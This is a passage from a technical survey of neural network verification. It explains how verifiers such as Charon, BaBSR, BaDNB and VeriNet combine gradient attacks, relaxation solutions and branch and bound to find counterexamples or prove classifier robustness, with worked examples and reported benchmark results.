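with the property y > −3d. At the corner where every input is 1, y = −5d and the property fails. At the opposite corner y = −2d and it holds. PGD reaches the first corner only from starts with s > 0. With two inputs, 2/9 of starts qualify, and ten runs find a counterexample 92% of the time. But a random input averages −0.5, and the average of many inputs rarely strays far from this. With 20 inputs only about one start in 200 has s > 0. With 784 inputs, Hoeffding's inequality puts the share below exp(−d/18), or about 10^−19. A well-chosen start would succeed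 at once. In this network the triangle relaxation has its minimum at the very corner that violates the property.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much restarts change the result on real classifiers. For several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts and recorded the final loss, which is higher when the network does worse. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. The paper concludes that gradient methods can solve the problem reliably in practice, though it doesn't rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. If 100,000 independent starts all miss such a point, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 3 starts in 100,000 lead to it. The example above has a counterexample that a far smaller fraction of starts can reach.

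*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially on networks trained for robustness. But each additional restart tends to help less, as figures collected by Tashiro and colleagues show for one robustly trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Accuracy here is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

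| Attack | Steps × runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, uniform starts | 20 × 20 | 46.06% |
| PGD, uniform starts, tuned | 1,000 × 180 | 44.51% |
| PGD, diversified starts | 20 × 20 | 44.45% |
| PGD, diversified starts, tuned | 150 × 20 | 44.00% |

Attacks from diversified starts did slightly better than attacks from uniform starts that used 450 times as much computation. This is probably because the network's outputs are similar for all uniform starts. Those outputs were 0.38 apart on average, compared with 6.41 for diversified starts. On an MNIST classifier, however, diversified starts lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points more than uniform starts did with the same amount of computation.

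Restarts also don't help when the gradient is zero at almost every starting point. Suppose that d inputs range from 0 to 1 and f = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + … + x_d − 0.9d). Wherever the inputs average less than 0.9, the ReLU is off, so f equals 1 and the gradient is zero. With 784 inputs, almost every random start is in this flat region, and PGD never leaves it. The traffic-sign classifiers that Ladner and colleagues list among the 2026 benchmarks use the sign function between their layers. Its slope is zero except at the jump, so plain PGD has no direction to follow anywhere.

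When a PGD run stops at a positive value, the result does not show whether that value is f* or only a local minimum. For this reason, Bunel and colleagues reject gradient descent as a verification method, and a verifier has to combine it with a method of proof.

### Charon: alternating attack and proof

*Optimization + Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor et al., 2019) presents Charon, a verifier that alternates between gradient search for counterexamples and proof attempts using abstraction. Charon checks whether a classifier gives the same label throughout a box of inputs, so f is the margin of that label over its closest rival.

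1. Run PGD on the box and let x* be the point it returns.
2. If f(x*) ≤ 0, return x* as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise try to prove the property by abstract interpretation. This method passes a simple shape through the layers, enlarging it where necessary so that it always contains every value the network can produce. If the final shape contains no violation, the box is safe.
4. If the proof fails, cut the box in two across one input and apply the whole procedure to each part.

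The shapes are boxes or zonotopes, which are polytopes symmetric about their centre. Charon can also use a union of several shapes, which is more precise but slower.

In the basic branch-and-bound loop, a positive upper bound does not help answer a yes/no question, but Charon uses it in a learned rule that chooses the type of shape and the position of the cut. The rule takes four quantities: the distance of x* from the centre of the box, the value f(x*), the size of the gradient at x* and the average width of the box. If f(x*) is close to zero, for example, the proof probably needs a more precise shape. Anderson and colleagues fitted the rule automatically to 12 properties of a collision-avoidance network.

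Cutting the box helps the attack as well as the proof. In the running example, a cut at x₁ = −0.5 leaves all the counterexamples in the left part. Only 1/36 of the starting points there have s > 0, compared with 2/9 in the whole box.

As described so far, Charon might run forever, because no proof can succeed on a box that contains a counterexample, and PGD could keep missing the counterexample however small the box becomes. Anderson and colleagues therefore change the test in step 2 to f(x*) ≤ δ, for some small positive δ. They prove that the procedure then always stops if each cut reduces the diameter of the box by at least a fixed factor and the diameter of the final shape is at most a constant K times that of the box.

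The reason is that a failed proof on a small box forces f(x*) to be small. If the proof fails, the final shape contains an output with f ≤ 0. It also contains the network's output at x*. Two outputs in the same shape differ in f by at most √2 times its diameter, so on a box of diameter D

f(x*) ≤ √2·K·D.

Once D is below δ/(√2·K), this would make f(x*) smaller than δ, and step 2 would already have stopped the search.

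The resulting guarantee, called δ-completeness, is that Charon either proves the property or returns an input with f ≤ δ. If f is between 0 and δ at that input, the input is not a counterexample and shows only that the property comes within δ of failing. The theorem also gives no practical time limit, because a box with hundreds of inputs shrinks very slowly when each cut halves only one range.

The experiments used 602 problems on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. In each problem, pixels above a brightness threshold could become brighter, up to the maximum, and the rest stayed fixed. Each problem had a limit of 1,000 seconds of processor time. On the 585 problems for fully connected networks, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, an earlier verifier that also splits the input box, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. The difference was largest for counterexamples, of which Charon found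 123, Reluplex one and ReluVal none.

This is strong evidence that a verifier needs some search for counterexamples, but it doesn't show how much PGD itself contributed, because the comparison is between whole programs and neither of the other two had a separate search of this kind. Random sampling in place of PGD might have found some of the 123. Part of Charon's overall lead also came from being better at proofs, since ReluVal solved only 35% to 70% of the safe problems that Charon did.

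### Repeated attacks and likely labels

OVAL, the branch-and-bound verifier whose code is *oval bab*, uses the MI-FGSM attack. The OVAL team adapted the attack from image classifiers to general properties for its competition entry, which it describes in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021). De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, ran the attack several times on each property with different settings, since some settings might work where others fail.

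They trained CIFAR-10 networks to be easy to verify and tested them with pixel changes of up to 2/255. On average, the networks still classified 66.39% of images correctly under MI-FGSM, and the verifier proved 61.97% safe. For the 4.4% of images in between, the attack found no counterexample and the verifier found no proof. This gap would probably be wider for networks trained without verification in mind.

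An attack's success rate also depends on how the benchmark's designers chose the size of the box. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the OVAL21 team first searches for the largest pixel change at which a popular iterative attack still fails, then for the smallest change at which a relaxation can no longer prove safety. Both steps exclude easy instances, so a similar attack may do worse on this benchmark than on boxes of a fixed size.

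A classifier with ten labels has nine wrong ones, and a counterexample for any of them shows that the classifier is not robust. Eager falsification tries the most likely wrong label first. In *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Wan and colleagues use bound propagation to compute a range for each label's score over the whole box. They then rank each wrong label by the highest score it could reach minus the lowest score of the correct label. If this difference is negative, the wrong label can never outscore the correct one in the box, so they discard it. They run an existing verifier on the remaining labels in ranked order and stop at the first counterexample. The method doesn't use gradient attacks, but the same ranking could determine which labels a gradient attack targets first.

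The order of the wrong labels depends on the size of the box. For one image of a "7", the ranking excluded every wrong label when pixels could change by up to 3, which proved the image safe. When pixels could change by up to 5, the most likely wrong label was "3", and with changes of up to 7 it was "9".

Guo and colleagues added the method to four verifiers and tested them on 100 MNIST images. The largest speed-up, on a convolutional network, reduced the total time from 2,362 seconds to 11. But all 100 images in that test were safe, so the gain came entirely from discarding impossible labels. The verifier Neurify already discards such labels, so its results are better evidence for the ranking itself. Its largest reported speed-up was a factor of 4.55. In most tests, labels higher in the ranking were also more likely to have a counterexample. In one test, the fourth label had more counterexamples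 than the first, which Guo and colleagues attribute to loose bounds.

### Attack stages in current verifiers

The 2026 competition report reprints each team's description of its verifier. Six of the thirteen mention a search for counterexamples by testing inputs.

| Verifier | Search | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | PGD | Before bound propagation |
| NNV | Simulation of a fixed number of samples | Before the proof |
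| Agate | A simple adversarial attack | In parallel with branch and bound |
| n2v | PGD | Not stated |
| ACT | Ideas from eager falsification, stochastic optimisation and tree search | As part of its search over subproblems |
| SobolBox | Evenly spread samples, then numerical optimisation | On its own, without a sound proof method |

The order of attack and proof mainly affects running time, because running the attack first delays the proof on safe instances. Agate avoids the choice by running both at once, but they then have to share a graphics processor. SuperSimple, the plainest combination, runs PGD, then bound propagation without any splitting, and gives up if neither produces an answer. It still finished ahead of four other verifiers.

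SobolBox treats the network as a black box and doesn't use gradients from a backward pass. It refines its most promising samples with a local optimiser and with particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate points move towards the best ones found so far.

The descriptions of the four highest-placed verifiers, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, mention no attack, but they are short and concentrate on proof methods, so the verifiers may still have one. α,β-CROWN certainly does. MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, lists settings for using it on the collision-avoidance networks, including 10,000 PGD restarts. The attack order is set to "after", so the verifier first attempts a proof by bound propagation. The options for splitting the input box include an "attack patience" of 80, which apparently makes the verifier attack again if the problem is still open after 80 rounds of splitting.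 So many restarts are practical because these networks are tiny and a graphics processor can run thousands of starts at once. On a large image classifier, each start takes far more computation, so far fewer are practical.

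## Evaluating the network at the relaxation solution

A verifier that has computed a lower bound usually already has a promising input. Minimising f over a relaxation gives the bound and the input and neuron values that attain it. The real network may be unable to produce those neuron values, but the input values always lie in the allowed set, so the verifier can run the network on them to get an upper bound on f*.

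### Reusing the linear program in BaBSR

Bunel and colleagues used this method in BaBSR, their 2020 verifier for image networks, which splits on ReLUs. BaBSR handles each subproblem in four steps.

1. Compute a range for the input of every ReLU, taking the better of interval arithmetic and a fast form of bound propagation.
2. Build the triangle relaxation from these ranges, add the constraints from earlier splits, and minimise f over it with the linear programming solver Gurobi.
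3. Record the minimum as the lower bound.
4. Keep the input part of the solution, discard the neuron values, run the network on the input and record the result as the upper bound.

Computing the upper bound requires one run of the network. For the smaller of the two MNIST networks in the paper, a run involves about 58,000 multiplications and takes well under a millisecond, while the linear program takes 0.17 seconds. Evaluating a random sample takes equally little computation, but with 784 inputs it rarely gets far towards the minimum.

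Unlike samples from the whole box, the relaxation solution also depends on the ReLU splits. Each split adds a constraint and replaces a triangle with a straight line, so the solution often changes. If the split ReLU is in a deeper layer, the new input may still violate the constraint in the real network, because the linear program applies the constraint to a relaxed value and the real value can have the opposite sign. This cannot happen in the first layer, where the program computes the ReLU's input exactly. In both cases, the network's output at the new input is a valid upper bound on f*.

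Bunel and colleagues mention that checking only whether the relaxation contains any point with f ≤ 0 takes less computation than step 2. This is enough to decide whether to discard the subproblem. But the solver may then return any such point, which is likely to be a worse candidate than the minimiser.

### When the solution is a true minimum

Let x̄ be the input part of a relaxation solution, and let z and v be the values that the solution gives to the input and output of a ReLU. Suppose that v = max(z, 0) at every ReLU. The relaxation leaves the linear layers unchanged, so the first-layer values of z are those that the network computes from x̄. The first-layer values of v are then also correct, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Therefore f(x̄) equals the lower bound ℓ. Since ℓ ≤ f* ≤ f(x̄), all three are equal and x̄ is a true minimiser.

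If the equation fails at some ReLUs, the same inequalities limit the error:

0 ≤ f(x̄) − f* ≤ f(x̄) − ℓ.

The verifier has both numbers on the right, so it can calculate how far above the minimum its upper bound can be. After splitting, ℓ must be the global lower bound, because another subproblem may contain the minimum. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an incorrect value at a ReLU does not matter if that ReLU has no effect on f.

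Splitting eventually makes the condition hold. Once every ReLU in a subproblem is fixed as on or off, no triangles remain, and the linear program returns the true minimiser for that activation pattern. A subproblem that contains a counterexample always has a negative lower bound, so the verifier never discards it. With enough time, a verifier that splits on ReLUs and evaluates the network at the solutions of its linear programs will find a counterexample if there is one, which random sampling does not guarantee.

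### Unique solutions and ties

The running example shows how well this can work and how it can fail. Take y = −|x₁ + x₂| with the unsafe property y > −3, so that f = y + 3, and start with the box [−2, 1] × [−2, 1], on which PGD fails from 2/9 of its starting points. The sum s = x₁ + x₂ ranges from −4 to 2. The top sides of the two triangles are

a ≤ (s + 4)/3 and b ≤ 2(2 − s)/3.

Adding them gives a + b ≤ (8 − s)/3, so y ≥ (s − 8)/3. This bound is smallest at s = −4, which only the corner (−2, −2) attains. The solution there has a = 0 and b = 4, as in the real network. One linear program and one run of the network find the counterexample, with f = −1, and prove that no input gives a lower value.

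On the original box, [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], the relaxation's lower bound is also exact, but the relaxation attains it at every input in the box. The solution at (2, 2) has a = 4 and b = 0, which match the network's values, so this input is a counterexample. The solution at (0, 0) has a = b = 2, but in the network both ReLUs output 0 and f = 3. This solution is spurious because it violates the property only in the relaxation.

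Which tied solution is returned depends on the solver. The simplex method, which moves from vertex to vertex of the feasible region, ends at one of the four corners of the box. Two corners are counterexamples, but the other two, (2, −2) and (−2, 2), are not, because the sum s is 0 and f is 3 there. An interior-point method, which approaches the solution through the inside of the region, tends towards the middle of the tied set. Here the middle is (0, 0), where f is highest.

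A single ReLU split removes the tie. If the verifier requires the first ReLU to be on, then a = s, and even with the old range for the second ReLU

y ≥ −s − (4 − s)/2 = −(s + 4)/2.

The right-hand side is smallest only at (2, 2). If the verifier requires the first ReLU to be off, then a = 0 and y ≥ −(4 − s)/2, and this bound is smallest only at (−2, −2). The solutions of both subproblems are counterexamples. Cutting the box at x₁ = 0 would also have worked, because in the half where x₁ is positive, s ranges from −2 to 4 and the relaxation has its only minimum at (2, 2).

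### Stopping the solver early: BaDNB

Solving linear programs took up most of BaBSR's time. Looser relaxations are faster to solve because they have closed-form solutions, as *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* notes, while the triangle relaxation needs an iterative solver. BaDNB, the verifier from *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, still uses the triangle relaxation but solves it only approximately, for hundreds of subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

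Its solver cuts the network into pieces at the layer boundaries. Neighbouring pieces each get their own copy of the values they share, and a multiplier weights the difference between each pair of copies. With the multipliers fixed, each piece is easy to minimise separately. The minimum puts each input at one end of its range and each unstable ReLU at one of the three corners of its triangle. The sum of these minima is a lower bound on f* for any choice of multipliers. The solver then adjusts each multiplier in proportion to the remaining difference and repeats, and it can stop after any step.

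A solver that stops early has no finished solution to reuse, so BaDNB runs the network on the input from the last round of minimisation. This input still gives a valid upper bound, but it may not belong to any solution of the relaxation.

The lower bound can then be tight while the input is a poor candidate counterexample, or the reverse. The table shows the solver's steps on the box [−2, 1] × [−2, 1], starting with dual variables of 0 and using a step size of 0.1. When a coefficient is 0, the paper's formula sets the input to the top of its range.

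| Step | Prices for the two ReLUs | Lower bound on f | Input | f at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | −3 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0.6 | −3 | (−2, −2) | −1 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.6 | −1 | (1, 1) | 1 |

After one step the lower bound has not improved, but the input is the true minimiser. After two steps the lower bound is exact, but the input is wrong again. The input part of the problem is linear, so its minimiser jumps from one corner to another whenever a coefficient changes sign, and the verifier tests only the last corner. In practice BaDNB starts with better values for the dual variables, which it gets from bound propagation. In this example they are 1/3 and 2/3, which give the exact bound and the right corner immediately.

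Computing bounds faster also produces more candidates, because the verifier tests one input per subproblem. On the smallest of three CIFAR-10 networks, replacing Gurobi with the approximate solver reduced BaBSR's average time from 1,352 to 809 seconds and raised the average number of subproblems from about 7,000 to 166,000. The reported times cover proofs and counterexamples together, so they don't show whether the extra candidates helped.

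### The corner from bound propagation

Without a solver, bound propagation produces a linear function a·x + c that never exceeds f on the box. The lower bound is the minimum of this function over the box, which occurs at a corner determined only by the signs of the coefficients in a. The verifier already finds this corner when it computes the bound, so testing it as a candidate counterexample takes only one more run of the network.

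The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) tests this corner on every subproblem. It first tries 40 steps of PGD and two quick forms of bound propagation, then runs branch and bound for up to 30 minutes per image. It also uses some of the corners as starting points for gradient attacks.

De Palma and colleagues mark a subproblem as infeasible if its lower bound exceeds the value of f at its corner. Discarding the subproblem is safe, although this test shows only that the corner lies outside it and other inputs may still lie inside. If f is negative at the corner, the verifier has found a counterexample and can stop. Otherwise, the lower bound is positive and the subproblem contains no counterexample.

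The coefficients in a resemble a gradient, and the verifier computes them in a similar way, with a backward pass through the network. When backpropagation reaches a ReLU, it multiplies the coefficient by 1 if the ReLU is on at the current input and by 0 if it is off. Bound propagation does the same for ReLUs that are always on or always off. For an unstable ReLU it multiplies by the slope of one of the two bounding lines:

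- u/(u − l), the slope of the top line, if the coefficient is negative
- α, the slope of the lower line, if the coefficient is positive

Both slopes are between 0 and 1. The first, u/(u − l), is the fraction of the range [l, u] on which the ReLU is on, so it equals the ReLU's average actual slope over that range. Methods choose α differently. One early method also uses u/(u − l), while CROWN, a widely used one, uses 1 if u is at least as large as −l and 0 otherwise. The vector a is therefore roughly a gradient averaged over the whole box. Going to the corner is like taking one gradient-sign step long enough to cross the box, using this average instead of the gradient.

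In the running example, the slope of f with respect to s is −1 where s is positive and +1 where s is negative. PGD follows whichever slope applies at its starting point. On [−2, 1] × [−2, 1], the bounding lines have slopes 1/3 and 2/3, which combine to −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3, the average slope of f over the range of s. Because this slope is positive, minimizing the relaxation sets both inputs to their lowest values, where the counterexample is.

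On [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], both slopes are 1/2 and cancel, so a is zero and the corner depends on how the verifier breaks ties. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses the bottom of the range when a coefficient is 0. That gives (−2, −2), which happens to be a counterexample. If the network computed −|x₁ − x₂|, the same rule would return the same corner, where f = 3.

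Averaging helps most where the real gradient is zero. An example is f = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + … + x_d − 0.9d) with inputs between 0 and 1. The ReLU is off at almost every starting point, so PGD cannot make progress from those points. The ReLU's input ranges from −0.9d to 0.1d, so its top line has slope 0.1. Every coefficient in a is then −0.1, and all inputs are 1 at the corner. With 784 inputs, f = −77.4 there.

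But this method can only propose corners. Take a single input between −2 and 2 and let

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1 = |x| − 1.

The counterexamples are the inputs between −1 and 1. The linear program finds x = 0 at once, because minimising f pushes both outputs down to the lower sides of their triangles, which coincide with the ReLU. Bound propagation with equal lower slopes gives the exact lower bound, −1, but its candidate is −2 or 2, the ends of the range, where f = 1. Splitting on the ReLUs doesn't help, because the candidate is still one end of the original range even with both fixed. PGD moves towards 0 from either side. A verifier that tests the corners given by bound propagation therefore also needs a gradient attack, a linear program or input splitting to find minima inside the box.

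### Spurious solutions as guides to branching

When the candidate is spurious, the verifier has to split the subproblem, and the failed candidate can help it choose where. This idea comes from program verification, where it is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. A tool checks a simplified model of a program, and if it finds a violation that the real program does not have, it makes the model more precise at the point responsible. The verifier in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also follows this pattern, and splits the problem on the sign of a "relational neuron" rather than on individual neurons.

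For bound propagation, it is possible to work out how much each ReLU contributes to the error. Replacing a ReLU's output by a line lowers the bound by |A|·g(x). Here A is the coefficient that the output has when the backward pass reaches it, and g(x) is the vertical distance between the line and the ReLU at the value that the real network computes on x. Adding up all the replacements gives, before any splits,

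f(x) − (a·x + c) = sum of |A|·g(x) over all unstable ReLUs.

At the corner x̄, the left-hand side is f(x̄) − ℓ, the gap between the upper and lower bounds. The candidate is therefore exact if every ReLU with a non-zero coefficient lies on its line. In the running example on [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], both top lines are 2 above the ReLU at (0, 0) and both coefficients are −1, so each ReLU contributes 2 to the gap of 4.

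Li and colleagues consider only the ReLUs that use the top line, where A is negative, and split on the one with the largest |A|·g(x̄). They leave out the others because α,β-CROWN, the verifier they modified, already adjusts the slope of the lower line to tighten the bound. It cannot adjust the top line, which depends only on l and u, so splitting is the main way to reduce the error from that line.

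Their example compares two ReLUs with equal coefficients. The first has the range [−2, 18] and the value 8 at the spurious input, where its top line is 1 too high. The second has the range [−4, 4] and the value 0, where its top line is 2 too high. A rule that splits the ReLU with the widest range would choose the first, although the second contributes twice as much to the error.

Li and colleagues considered two other ways to get the spurious input. A linear program would give the exact minimiser of the relaxation, but it would run on the CPU while the rest of the computation runs on a GPU. PGD would be fast, but a failed attack ends at a point that satisfies the property and may not violate it in the relaxation either. That point would not show which part of the relaxation caused the proof to fail.

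They compared their rule with two others inside α,β-CROWN. BaBSR's rule uses one backward pass to estimate how much each split would improve the lower bound. FSB, which BaDNB introduced, selects a few promising ReLUs in each layer and computes bounds for both halves of the split on each one. The table gives the mean number of branches and the mean time.

| Network | BaBSR's rule | Spurious input | FSB |
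|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

The new rule beat BaBSR's on two of the four networks and lost to it on the other two. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four and had the lowest mean time on three. A few hard instances have a large effect on the means. On the Wide network, the new rule had a median of 4 branches, against 5 for BaBSR's, and was at least as fast on 93% of instances. On the Deep network and the MNIST one, its median was 0 branches, so most instances there did not test the rule.

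Further tests changed one part of the rule at a time. Measuring the distances at the centre of the box instead of the spurious input raised the mean from 8 to 11 branches on the Deep network and from 52,884 to 79,847 on the Wide one. The spurious input therefore helped on the Wide network, although BaBSR's rule, which doesn't use it, still had a lower mean there. Replacing the coefficients with the network's real gradient at the spurious input had a far larger effect, raising the means to about 311,000 and 695,000. The real gradient is zero at any ReLU that is off, even if the relaxation error there is large.

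Ignoring the lower lines also helped. On instances that both versions solved, counting the errors from both lines took an average of 43,855 branches on the Base network, compared with 578 for the top lines alone. Across the three CIFAR-10 networks, the version with top lines alone needed fewer branches on 124 instances, the same number on 167 and more on only one. (These are sums of the figures for each network, which don't match the printed totals.)

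### Comparing relaxation solutions with random samples

Experiments provide much weaker evidence that relaxation solutions make better candidates than random samples. Bunel and colleagues tested five branch-and-bound methods in 2020 that between them use both kinds of upper bound, but the methods also differ in other ways.

| Method | Choice of split | Ranges of hidden neurons | Input for the upper bound |
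|---|---|---|---|
| BaB | Longest input range | Linear programs | Random samples |
| BaBSB | Input with the best estimated bound | Linear programs | Random samples |
| reluBaB | First unstable ReLU | Linear programs | Random samples |
| BaBSR | ReLU with the largest estimated effect | Fast bounds | Relaxation solution |
| BaBSRL | ReLU with the largest estimated effect | Linear programs for one layer, fast bounds for the rest | Relaxation solution |

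No two of these methods differ only in the last column. The closest pair is reluBaB and BaBSRL, which both split on ReLUs and use linear programs to compute the ranges of hidden neurons. But BaBSRL uses linear programs this way for only one layer, and it chooses its splits differently. BaBSRL did better than reluBaB on TwinStream, a data set of small networks. The upper bounds cannot account for this difference, because every instance in TwinStream is safe.

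On the easier properties of the smaller MNIST network, reluBaB solved nothing within 100 seconds, while BaBSR did better than an exact solver. Sampling is unlikely to be the main reason for reluBaB's failure. The network has 442 ReLUs after the first layer, and finding both ends of their ranges takes 884 linear programs. At up to 0.17 seconds each, a single subproblem could take 150 seconds, so reluBaB may have run out of time before it tested many inputs of any kind. Bunel and colleagues also attribute the failure to the time needed to compute its tight bounds. They attribute BaBSR's lead over Planet and Reluplex to its choice of splits and its ability to stop early at a counterexample, but they don't separate the two effects.

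Later experiments on these verifiers also don't keep the lower bounds and splits fixed while changing only the input on which the verifier runs the network. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* changes the lower bounds, the choice of splits and the ranges of hidden neurons one at a time, but always takes its upper bounds from the lower-bound computation. Li and colleagues change only the rule for choosing splits. De Palma and colleagues count an image as empirically robust if PGD, the corners and the later gradient attacks all fail, so their results don't show how many counterexamples the corners found on their own.

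## Gradient descent from a spurious solution: VeriNet

If the input from a relaxation satisfies the property in the real network, BaBSR splits the subproblem and solves another relaxation. But there may be a counterexample close to that input, and a few steps of gradient descent may find it. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2020), built this search from the relaxation's solution into a verifier called VeriNet. The paper omits some of the settings, which Henriksen (2019) gives in a master's thesis with the same title.

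### From the linear program to the gradient search

VeriNet checks whether a classifier gives the correct label throughout a box. It treats each wrong label t separately, with the objective

f_t(x) = (score of the correct label) − (score of label t).

VeriNet computes its lower bounds with symbolic interval propagation, which propagates bounds forwards from the input. It bounds each unstable ReLU with input range [l, u] between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), one along the top of the triangle relaxation and one through the origin. The vertical gap between them is −ul/(u − l). VeriNet passes one linear function through the network as if every ReLU were on its lower line, and records how much each gap could change the result. It then subtracts every change that could lower f_t, which gives a linear lower bound, a·x + c.

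VeriNet handles each subproblem as follows.

1. Compute the bound a·x + c for every wrong label t.
2. For each t, ask a linear programming solver for any input in the box that satisfies the split constraints and has a·x + c ≤ 0. If there is none, ignore t here and in all later splits of this subproblem.
3. If no wrong label remains, mark the subproblem as safe.
4. Otherwise, run the network on the inputs that the solver returned. If it gives any of them a wrong label, stop and report a counterexample.
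5. If all of them are spurious, start gradient descent on f_t from each one. After every step, clip the input to the box and test it.
6. If this also fails, split the ReLU whose gap has the largest estimated effect on the output bounds, and repeat the procedure on both parts.

The search in step 5 ends when it finds a counterexample, when f_t changes by less than a set fraction, or after a fixed number of steps. Henriksen allowed at most five steps and used the Adam optimiser with a step size of 0.1. Adam scales the step for each input according to the recent size of its gradient.

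VeriNet ran the gradient search only on every fifth branch, because the search cannot help on safe instances. According to another passage of the thesis, it ran at every fifth level of the search tree. The search took a few per cent of the total running time. Most of the rest went on symbolic interval propagation, which carries a coefficient for every input through every layer.

### Results on unsafe instances

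The main experiments used three fully connected MNIST networks with 48, 100 and 1,024 ReLUs. Pixels could change by up to 1, 2, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels out of 255. Each combination of network and pixel range was tested on 50 or 100 images, with a time limit of one hour per image. The main baseline was Neurify, then the fastest complete verifier for networks with many inputs. Like VeriNet, Neurify runs the network on the linear program's solution, but if that solution is spurious, it goes straight to splitting.

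According to Henriksen, VeriNet found 454 counterexamples in a total of 9.66 seconds, and none took longer than a second. Neurify found 444 of them in 6,023 seconds. Of the other ten, it timed out on nine and stopped with a numerical error on one. If each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, VeriNet was 3,978 times as fast. Henriksen and Lomuscio report 4,068, based on slightly different totals.

The nine timeouts make up 84% of Neurify's time in this calculation. Without them VeriNet would still be more than 600 times as fast, but the exact speedup depends on the time limit.

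VeriNet found a counterexample within a second in every case counted as unsafe, but these were only the cases in which at least one of the two verifiers found one. Both verifiers timed out on another 81 cases, most of them on the largest network. On that network, with changes of up to 10 levels, VeriNet found counterexamples for 14 of the 49 images, proved none safe and left 35 undecided. Some of the 35 may have counterexamples that the gradient search missed.

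When the first search failed, splitting rarely led to a counterexample. Only one of the 454 counterexamples required any splitting, and VeriNet found it at depth 5.

VeriNet also did better than Neurify on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. With changes of up to 15 levels, it found counterexamples for 19 of 50 images, compared with 12 for Neurify. Henriksen and Lomuscio attribute this to the gradient search. But Neurify never splits the convolutional layers of this network, so it stopped on the remaining images before the hour was up.

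On a CIFAR-10 network with about 56,000 ReLUs, too large for Neurify, VeriNet found counterexamples for 23 of 50 images when pixels could change by one level. It found all of them before the first split, and the other 27 images remained undecided.

### The gradient search and its starting point

Henriksen attributes almost all of the speed-up on unsafe MNIST cases to the gradient search, because VeriNet hardly ever had to split. The comparison with Neurify supports this. Before the first split, both programs compute the same bounds and test an input from a linear program. Where Neurify had to split, its input was spurious, while VeriNet usually needed at most five gradient steps to find a counterexample. This is not conclusive, because the two programs' solvers can return different inputs. Henriksen also doesn't report how many of the 454 inputs were already counterexamples before the first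 gradient step.

Neither the thesis nor the paper tests how much the starting point contributes, which would require running the same search from random inputs. Henriksen ran VeriNet with the gradient search turned off, but only to check the software. Any case reported as unsafe with the search but safe without it would reveal a mistake. This check exposed several bugs during development, but the thesis gives no running times for those runs.

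Random starts might have worked about as well, because the final loss depended little on the starting point in the MNIST tests by Mądry and colleagues.

VeriNet's large step size also makes the exact starting point less important. Adam's first step moves each pixel by almost the full step size, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. If the networks take pixel values between 0 and 1, a box that allows changes of 10 levels is 0.078 wide, so a step of 0.1 moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to one end of its allowed range. (If the values ran from 0 to 255, five steps would cover only half a brightness level, too little to explain the results.) For every radius except 15, the point reached after one step would depend only on the signs of the gradient at the start. Those signs are much the same everywhere in a small box where the network is nearly linear.

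### When a relaxation start should help

The starting point matters more when gradient descent leads to different minima from different parts of the box. In the running example on [−2, 1] × [−2, 1], with f = 3 − |s| and s = x₁ + x₂, a random start leads to the wrong corner with probability 2/9. VeriNet's parallel lines have a gap of 4/3 at each of the two ReLUs, so its bound is

f ≥ 3 + s/3 − 8/3 = (s + 1)/3.

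This is positive when s is above −1, so the linear program can only return inputs with s ≤ −1. Gradient descent from any of these leads towards the counterexamples at (−2, −2). From (−1, 0), for example, steps of 0.5 go through (−1.5, −0.5) and (−2, −1) to (−2, −1.5), where f = −0.5. The linear program does not return points near the wrong corner because the bound proves there are no counterexamples there.

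A random start is better on the original box, [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. The bound on this box is −1 at every input, so the linear program rules out nothing and the solver may return (2, −2). The gradient is zero at that point, so the search never moves, while almost any random start leads to a counterexample.

The same problem arises whenever the bounds are loose enough for a·x + c to be negative throughout the box. The input then depends on how the solver works and doesn't indicate where counterexamples might be. Loose bounds are most likely on large networks with wide boxes, which is also where VeriNet left most of its cases undecided.

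VeriNet loses more information by asking for any input that satisfies the inequality, when it could ask for the one that minimises the bound. The difference shows in the earlier example with d inputs between −2 and 1, where

y = −5·ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s)

and the property is y > −3d. VeriNet's lines give the bound f ≥ −s − d. Its minimum is at the corner where every input is 1, which is a counterexample. But the inequality −s − d ≤ 0 holds whenever the inputs average at least −1. The solver could therefore return a point with a third of the inputs at 1 and the rest at −2. Gradient descent from there lowers every input to −2, where f = d and the property holds.

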